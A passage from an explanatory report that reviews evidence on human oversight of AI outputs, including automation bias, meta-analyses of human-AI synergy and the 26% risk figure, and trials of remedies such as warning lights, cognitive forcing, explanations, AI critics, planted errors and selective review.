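The evidence on authority and accountability is somewhat better. Albright's comparison suggests that reviewers follow advice partly because it protects them from blame. In Allegheny County, the slight automation bias appeared where screeners needed permission to disagree, although those cases also had the highest scores. Making reviewers more accountable to the public does not necessarily help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants.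 Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed, and the judges went back to their old habits soon after the vote.

Discussion with colleagues may help too. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, the algorithm improved fairness more when larger teams used it. But the agency did not assign workers to teams at random, so the larger teams may have differed in other ways.

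## What pooled analyses of many studies find

Studies of human review often disagree, partly because many had only a few dozen participants, and small samples can give very different results by chance. A meta-analysis reduces the influence of chance by averaging the results of many studies. Researchers search for every study that meets set criteria, convert the results to a common scale, and give more weight to the more precise ones. In the usual random-effects method, each weight is 1/(v + τ²), where v is the study's sampling variance and τ² is the variance of the true effects between studies. When the true effects differ greatly, large and small studies get almost equal weight.

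The scale is often Hedges' g, which allows researchers to combine studies that measured performance in different units:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂)/S.

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of two groups, S is the standard deviation of scores within the groups, and J is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. If people with AI average 78 points, people without it average 75, and S is 10, then g is about 0.3. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

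### Where the 26% figure comes from

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review focused on healthcare, reports the often-cited finding that wrong decision support raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), sets out the calculation. Her search returned 13,821 papers, but she found only four studies similar enough to pool, dating from 1995 to 2009. In three, participants read electrocardiograms (ECGs) with or without a computer's interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for medication errors using either computer-generated or handwritten orders.

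| Task and year of study | Wrong decisions with faulty computer output | Wrong decisions without it | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECGs, 1995 | 87% | 70% | 1.24 |
| ECGs, 2003 | 52% | 43% | 1.19 |
| Medication orders, 2006 | 53% | 40% | 1.31 |
| ECGs, 2009 | 40% | 26% | 1.57 |
| All four | 54% | 42% | 1.26 |

The pooled ratio is 1.26, with a 95% interval from 1.11 to 1.44. All four studies had a comparison group that did not see the faulty output, and people in those groups still got 42% of the decisions wrong. At the pooled ratio, about four in five of the errors people made with the faulty output would have happened without it.

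The 26% is a relative increase, equal to about 12 percentage points here, and it applies only to cases where the software is wrong. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, its bad advice adds about 0.6 errors per 100 cases. It would make up for these errors if its correct advice raised accuracy in the other cases by even one percentage point.

The estimate is less reliable than its interval suggests. Thirty physicians made all 360 readings in the 2003 study, but the calculation treats them as independent. The medication study fits poorly because it compared two kinds of order and didn't test advice. Leaving it out would lower the ratio only to about 1.25. None of the studies involved a language model.

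Goddard also describes four studies in which people abandoned a right answer after consulting software in 6% to 11% of cases. This rate is a more direct sign of harm because it excludes people who were already wrong, but the studies had no control for people who would have changed their minds anyway. The software still helped overall in at least two of the studies. In one, clinicians' right answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though they switched from right to wrong in 7% of cases.

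### Better than a person but worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested for synergy using only experiments that measured a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. They found 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which provided 370 effect sizes because many experiments tested several conditions.

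| Performance of person and AI together | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Compared with the better of person or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks only | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
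| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did considerably better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, as in the invented scenario A.

Decision tasks, in which participants chose between fixed options, are the closest match to human review. In most of them, both the person and the AI made a complete decision, and the person usually had the final say. Creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image, gave better results than decision tasks, and the difference was statistically significant. But there were only 34 effect sizes for creation tasks, too few to establish that a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone.

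Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, which is plausible, an operator who improves a model without improving its reviewers could turn a gain from review into a loss, as also follows from the algebra of rare errors.

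The overall figure of −0.23 therefore depends on which tasks researchers chose. It is roughly what one would expect if the AI was better alone in about 70% of the comparisons. With an even split, the average would be about −0.04. The results also varied widely, and 97.7% of that variation (the I² measure) was not due to sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

The test for synergy is also slightly too strict. It compares the combination with the higher of the person's and the AI's measured scores, and the higher score tends to be the one that benefited from luck. This makes the combination look a little worse than it is, especially when the person and the AI are nearly equal.

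An operator may have reason to keep a human reviewer even if the reviewer lowers average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, which overall accuracy counts the same as trivial ones. Where the law or safety rules out letting the AI decide, comparing the person and AI together with the person alone is more useful than comparing them with the AI alone.

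### The dispute over feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* that these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-analysed all 74 papers in the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session and no practice, and the median number of trials was 30. Only 10 of the 74 papers had any condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

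Berger and colleagues then compared synergy with and without feedback. The brackets give 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies where the AI explained its output | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

A Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit a model in which feedback matters than one in which it doesn't. Across all studies the factor was 2.4, which is weak evidence that feedback matters. Among studies with explanations it was 21, which is strong evidence. Among studies without them it was 0.6, which slightly favors no effect.

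Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback whether the AI is reliable. This is plausible, because a fluent explanation may persuade someone who never finds out that it was wrong. But the conclusion goes further than the data allow, because no study in the set experimentally varied whether people got feedback. The comparison is therefore between different studies, which may also have differed in their tasks, participants or incentives. Berger and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with each of the original paper's study characteristics, but that can't account for characteristics nobody recorded. The estimate for explanations with feedback is also based on only 24 effect sizes, compared with 148 for explanations without it.

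Feedback could also have a larger effect than these figures show. Most studies reported only an average over all trials, so early mistakes could mask later learning. In three studies with trial-level data, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to align with a better-performing AI, but only when they had informative signals.

Feedback of this kind is easy to give for an invented citation, because someone can look the citation up. It is much harder to give in hiring, because an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done. Even seeing outcomes may not be enough, since physicians in the invented-disease experiments by Vinas and colleagues kept trusting a worthless label.

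The two teams disagree less than it seems, because Berger and colleagues accept Vaccaro and colleagues' estimate of how human-AI combinations performed in existing experiments. Whether better-designed work would reliably produce synergy remains open, and a comparison across existing studies can't settle it.

### Newer systems

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were not generative, so its average might not apply to language models. The loss may also have been disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they considered only studies from 2022 and 2023.

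A larger update gives little support to that hint. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that continues the 2024 work, found a gain over people alone of 0.53 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61), based on 1,955 effect sizes. The combination again did worse than the better of person or AI, with a g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). This is evidence against the idea that newer systems have made synergy normal, but the interval overlaps with the earlier one, so it isn't good evidence that the loss has grown. Only 171 of the effect sizes, about 9%, came from studies that also tested the AI alone.

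The average gain appears to be smaller for physicians who use language models to diagnose patients. Across 15 studies from January 2020 to June 2025, with 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations, physicians with a language model were more accurate than physicians without one, by a g of 0.20 (0.12 to 0.29). This result does not compare them with the model alone, and the size of the gain varied substantially between studies.

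*A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology* (2026), a preliminary conference poster, pools five studies and reports an odds ratio of 4.89 (95% interval 2.14 to 11.18) for following incorrect AI recommendations. For comparison, Goddard's raw counts would give an odds ratio of about 1.6. Goddard's figure of 1.26 is a risk ratio, which is lower than an odds ratio when errors are common.

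Much of the remaining difference may come from the choice of comparison. For inexperienced radiologists, the poster gives an odds ratio of 15.57 and the same fall in accuracy that Sánchez reports from the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. That experiment had no unaided readings. If correct suggestions improve accuracy, an odds ratio that compares readings made with correct and incorrect suggestions overstates the harm from incorrect ones, because it also includes the benefit of correct ones.

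### Biases in the averages

Publication bias arises when studies with impressive results are more likely to be published. It often shows up as larger effects in small studies, because these are published mainly when chance has given them a large effect. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern in the comparison with people alone and did not correct for it, so the true gain is probably somewhat below 0.64. They did not find it in the comparison with the better partner, where the average was negative. Publication bias is also an unlikely explanation for that negative average, because journals would be expected to favour successful combinations. Goddard had too few studies to test for publication bias.

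Pooling studies doesn't remove a weakness that most of them share. For example, pooling twenty experiments with many planted errors gives a more precise estimate for a system that is often wrong, but not for one whose errors are rare.

These meta-analyses also pool measures of overall performance or of errors after wrong advice. They don't estimate how often reviewers catch fabricated statements in a language model's text, or whether review narrows gaps between groups. For example, a reviewer could raise average accuracy while treating women's applications worse.

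None of these pooled analyses covers fine-tuning either, since they compare people with and without AI, not models before and after further training. Pooling the fine-tuning experiments would be difficult because many use the same few open models from the Qwen and Llama families, so ten experiments may amount to repeated tests of two or three models. They also define fabrication differently: Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers to questions the model got right before training, whereas Wei and colleagues count every wrong answer.

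## Trials of ways to make human review catch more

The averages from existing experiments describe review as it was done, and other ways of reviewing might catch more. Some researchers have changed how reviewers work and measured whether they then caught more errors. A fair test also has to count false corrections.

### Warning lights on doubtful advice

After their experiment with planted diagnostic errors, Qazi and colleagues tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians judged six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light from red to green with an accuracy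 rating averaged from three other language models, each from a different family. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is a useful gain from a measure that requires little of the reviewer, but the interval includes very small gains. The physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which helped. The score combines all six cases, so it isn't a catch rate, and it could hide cases where physicians rejected good advice because of a false warning. The researchers registered a plan for 50 participants. If they decided to recruit more after seeing early results, the interval would be too narrow, though there is no sign that they did.

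The warning fails when the checking models share the error. Suppose each of three models rates advice 90 if it seems right and 20 if it seems doubtful. If all three rate a wrong diagnosis 20, the average is 20. If one rates it 90, the average rises to about 43. If all three rate it 90, the average is 90 and the light is green, which gives the reviewer a reason to trust the wrong diagnosis.

Shared errors can make reviewers catch less with the lights than without them. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of errors when there are no lights, 80% of errors marked red and 20% of errors marked green. They would then catch 68% of all errors if a fifth were marked green and the rest red, but only 32% if four fifths were marked green. In this example, the lights help only if fewer than two thirds of the errors are marked green.

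The lights probably performed better in the trial than they would in ordinary use. Researchers had written the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so there was no particular reason to expect the other models to make the same ones. Errors that ChatGPT makes by itself may come from gaps or mistakes in training data that other models also learned from. A better test would use natural errors and report results separately for red and green lights.

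### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance of advice, such as making the reviewer answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these with 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of cases. Depending on the design, participants had to decide before seeing its suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to see it.

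| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, but participants still did much worse on those cases than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed because, judging from the averages, forcing also lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. If the same rates held with only 5% of suggestions wrong, forcing would lower overall accuracy by nearly 4 points.

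Results did not differ significantly between the three designs, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and people tended to handle the AI's errors better with designs they liked and trusted less. But the average difference in liking was small (3.62 versus 3.78 on a five-point scale).

The results with generated text are less encouraging. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) asked 34 employees of a large company to correct a chatbot's answers about workplace policies. The corrected answers were meant as fine-tuning data, so a later model could learn any fabrications they missed. Each person reviewed eight answers, four of them fabricated. For half of the eight, they had help that depended on their group. They either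 wrote their own answer first, read the source document first, or saw relevant passages highlighted.

Fabricated answers lowered the average quality score from 5.77 to 4.34 on a six-question checklist. None of the three measures significantly reduced this harm, though the study had so few people that it could have missed a moderate benefit. The employees rejected most of the fabrications, using the AI's text in 13% of the tasks with fabricated answers, compared with 92% of the others. Writing their own answer before seeing the AI's did not always stop them from using a fabrication. One person correctly wrote that they did not have the information, then saw the AI's invented rule about retirement benefits and sent a version of that instead.

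In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging the drafts, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

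People who answered the assumptions questions accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than the what-if group, but not significantly fewer than the group that had no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for individual differences, the assumptions questions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that either exercise works better than ordinary review, although Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions questions reduced over-reliance most effectively. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, but that group accepted the most faulty drafts.

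Forcing has also failed in tasks other than text review. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, which covers diagnosis without AI, reports mixed results from training clinicians to use forcing strategies, including no reduction in errors among medical students.

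Making reviewers decide first can also delay good advice until they have settled on an answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues cite earlier research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had. Operators who make reviewers decide first should therefore expect to lose some of the AI's help, as well as the time reviewers spend answering unaided.

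### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation helps reviewers catch errors if it is easier to check than the answer itself. Otherwise, it may only make the answer more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested explanations with 1,626 people who judged the tone of beer and book reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations added no significant benefit over showing the AI's confidence. The explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

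In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exits of mazes. On easy mazes, people followed wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, people followed wrong answers less often when they had an explanation. Explanations that were easier to understand worked better, and people also relied less on wrong answers when correct answers earned them more money.

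This suggests a simple rule. If a check always finds the error, it is worth doing when

pL > C,

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, L is the cost to the reviewer of missing an error, and C is the cost of checking. Suppose 2% of citations are false and missing one costs a lawyer 100 minutes of later work. Checking a citation is then worth up to two minutes. If a working link cuts the check from five minutes to one, the lawyer has a reason to do it. A paragraph about why the case is relevant doesn't reduce the cost of finding out whether it exists.

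*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people over-relied less on language model answers that listed sources. But a real source may not support the claim beside it, so checking that the link works is not enough.

Physicians have a harder task when they must check a whole line of reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with brief descriptions and scans. Some radiologists worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three forms.

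| GPT-4's advice | AI's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

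(The ranges in the last column separate wrong diagnoses with correct explanations from those with incorrect ones.)

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best overall result, 7.2 points better than a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it (last column), which doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' belief that the reasoning helped them spot flawed advice. The AI was right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step, which could explain up to 5 of the 7.2 points. The reasoning still had a benefit after the researchers adjusted for the AI's accuracy, but they found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases where all three forms were equally right or wrong.

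The result is good evidence that the form of advice matters and a reason to be wary of long lists of possible diagnoses, but it is weak evidence that explanations help physicians catch errors. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and likewise found that explanations can increase trust in both right and wrong recommendations.

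### AI critics and their false alarms

A critic is a model that points out specific problems in another model's output. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained critics to find errors in AI-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but they sometimes described bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

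This suggests having the model search for errors and a person check what it finds. But those critics date from 2024, and the main tests involved code, which people can often run to settle a dispute. The 2026 trial of warning lights tested a related idea, but a light shows only that something may be wrong, while a critic can identify the suspicious dose for the physician to look up.

False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a critic flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. It produces 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only about one in seven is correct. Checking all 114 at five minutes each takes nine and a half hours. Reviewers will spoil good outputs if they act on every alarm, and they may start dismissing true alarms once they get used to false ones.

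A critic can also make people less likely to look for errors it didn't flag, as happened when AI left cancers unmarked on mammograms. A trial should therefore measure how often reviewers catch the errors the critic misses, both with and without its help.

### Planting errors to measure attention

Airport security has a way to measure how often screeners catch weapons during ordinary work. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and afterwards notifies the screener that the image was a test. An operator could similarly add false citations to AI drafts and record how many the reviewers catch, as long as someone removes every planted error before a draft is sent out.

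The results can also help estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, a catch rate of 60%, and correct 24 real ones over the same period. If real errors are equally hard to spot, the drafts contained about 24/0.6 = 40 of them, and about 16 got through. With only 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 46% to 74%, so the number that got through could plausibly be from 8 to 28. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, the estimate of how many got through will be too low.

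Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. In 2007 experiments on rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a good cut-off for deciding whether a target was present when targets became rare again. This fits the pooled results on outcome feedback, but the evidence comes from visual search, and we can only guess whether the same practice would help people check facts in generated text.

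### Second readers and selective review

In the earlier illustrations, a second reader raised the catch rate from 60% to between 75% and 84%. Hiding the first reader's verdict from the second helps preserve that benefit. For generated text, it may also help if one reader answers from the source document without seeing the AI's draft, so that the same fluent error can't mislead both. Breast screening routinely uses two readers, but the experiments on generated text described here did not test this.

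A second reader roughly doubles review hours, so an operator may prefer to send only uncertain cases to people. The company described earlier had time to check 300 of its 2,000 daily replies carefully. It would catch three or four of the day's 40 errors by choosing replies at random. If a confidence score placed half of the errors among the 300 most doubtful replies, reviewers would catch 12 with the same amount of work.

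The Swedish breast-screening trial is strong evidence that selective second reading can work, but radiologists still read every scan, so the trial doesn't support releasing low-risk outputs unread. It also doesn't show that a language model's confidence reliably indicates whether an output is fabricated. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, checking whether the model gave consistent answers removed only a third of Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers. A system that used this check to select cases for review would classify the remaining errors as low-risk.

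The company should therefore use some of its 300 checks on a random sample of the replies that look safe. Otherwise it won't find out if the score stops working, because reviewers will never see the confident errors.

### Finding bias across many decisions

Selective review does little for bias if a tool makes biased rejections with high confidence, so an operator still needs audits by group. The smaller the gap between groups, the more decisions an audit needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between selection rates of 40% for men and 28% for women at the 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 240 people in each group. For rates of 40% and 37%, the auditor needs about 4,100 in each group. A small employer could therefore go years without making enough decisions to detect a modest bias.

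Paired tests of the tool need fewer real applicants, but they can't replace an audit of the final decisions, because they miss biases like the one against career breaks and any that recruiters add.

Changing how a biased tool words its advice may also limit the harm it does. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. Biased recommendations to call the police made people choose the police more often for Black and Muslim men. When the AI only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending an action, people's decisions stayed unbiased. This approach is promising for tools that now tell recruiters whom to reject, but it would need to be tested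 in hiring.

### Comparing evidence, time and errors addressed

Selective review has the strongest field evidence, but that evidence comes from medical images. Among measures tested on language-model output, the warning lights have the clearest positive result, from one small trial with planted errors. The time estimates below are mostly inferred from how each measure works, because the trials rarely show how many extra minutes reviewers spend per error caught.

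| Measure | Evidence that it improves review | Tested on generated text? | Reviewer's time | Errors it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning lights | Moderate: one randomised trial | Yes | Probably little extra | Errors the checking models don't share |
| Deciding first | Mixed | Yes, without a clear benefit | Time for an unaided answer | Errors the reviewer could avoid alone |
| Explanations | Mixed; better when they make checking easier | Yes | More reading, but sometimes faster checks | Claims the reviewer can verify |
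| AI critics | Moderate for code, weaker elsewhere | Yes, mainly code | Time to check every flag, including false ones | Specific errors the critic can find |
| Planted errors | Indirect, from visual search | No | Grows with the number planted | Inattention and unknown catch rates |
| Second reader | Established in breast screening | No | About double | Errors that only one reader would miss |
| Selective review | Strong in breast screening | Not as a way to assign human review | Can fall substantially | Errors with low model confidence |
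| Group audits | Strong statistical basis, little trial evidence | Not in these trials | None per case, but needs an analyst | Systematic bias between groups |
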